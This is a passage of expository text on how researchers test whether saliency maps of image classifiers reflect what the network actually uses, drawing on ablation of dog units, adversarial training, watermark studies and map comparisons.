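If dog units cause the false marks, removing them should dim the marks on the dogs more than removing other units does, and should not change the marks on the meaningless shapes. If edges and contrast are enough to cause the false marks, the map should mark the shapes as brightly as the dogs before any units are removed, and removing the dog units should change little.

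For some maps, researchers can find part of the answer without redrawing anything. Before its negative values are set to zero, a Grad-CAM map is a sum with one term for each unit. If the value at the dog's position is 5 and the dog units contribute 4 of that, most of the mark comes from them. Concept relevance propagation divides LRP maps among units in a similar way. Researchers would still need step 2 to show that the mark is false, because a dog unit with a large share of the map might also affect the network's answer.

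### When the maps can be trusted

Some combinations of networks and methods pass these tests. Input gradients marked the right block when the digit's position was fixed, and also when the network had undergone *adversarial training* (training on pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes). In adversarially trained networks, Shah and colleagues found that highly ranked pixels were also the more informative ones on all four collections of ordinary pictures they tried. Adversarial training doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network, because it produces a different one.

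But researchers haven't shown that any one method passes all of these tests. Grad-CAM did well in all three comparisons with pasted dogs, but the watermark study did not test it. Plain gradients did well with pasted dogs and badly with BlockMNIST. Deconvolution did well with lightness but not with watermarks. RectGrad's good result on the random patch comes from its designers.

Comparing saliency maps is often more reliable than reading a single map, but it depends on what is compared. Clark and colleagues subtracted the map of a picture without the watermark from the map of the same picture with it. Almost nothing but the watermark was left for all three kinds of training, so the comparison didn't show which networks used it. Comparing two networks on the same picture worked better for Yang and Kim, at least with Grad-CAM. Outside an experiment, though, there is seldom a second network that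 is known not to use the feature.

Comparing two classes, as with the "runway" and "harbour" scores, needs only one network. A map of the difference between two scores would also keep the sign that the watermark study discarded, so it could separate pixels that favour "dog" from pixels that favour "cat". But such a map can't correct for a method that depends on the colour code, because multiplying by pixel values affects the difference just as it affects each score.

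A map can also be useful without being evidence of what the network relies on. The LRP map of the horse pictures might have marked the watermark even if the network had ignored it. But it led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the watermark, and they could then check whether it appeared mainly in training pictures of one class.
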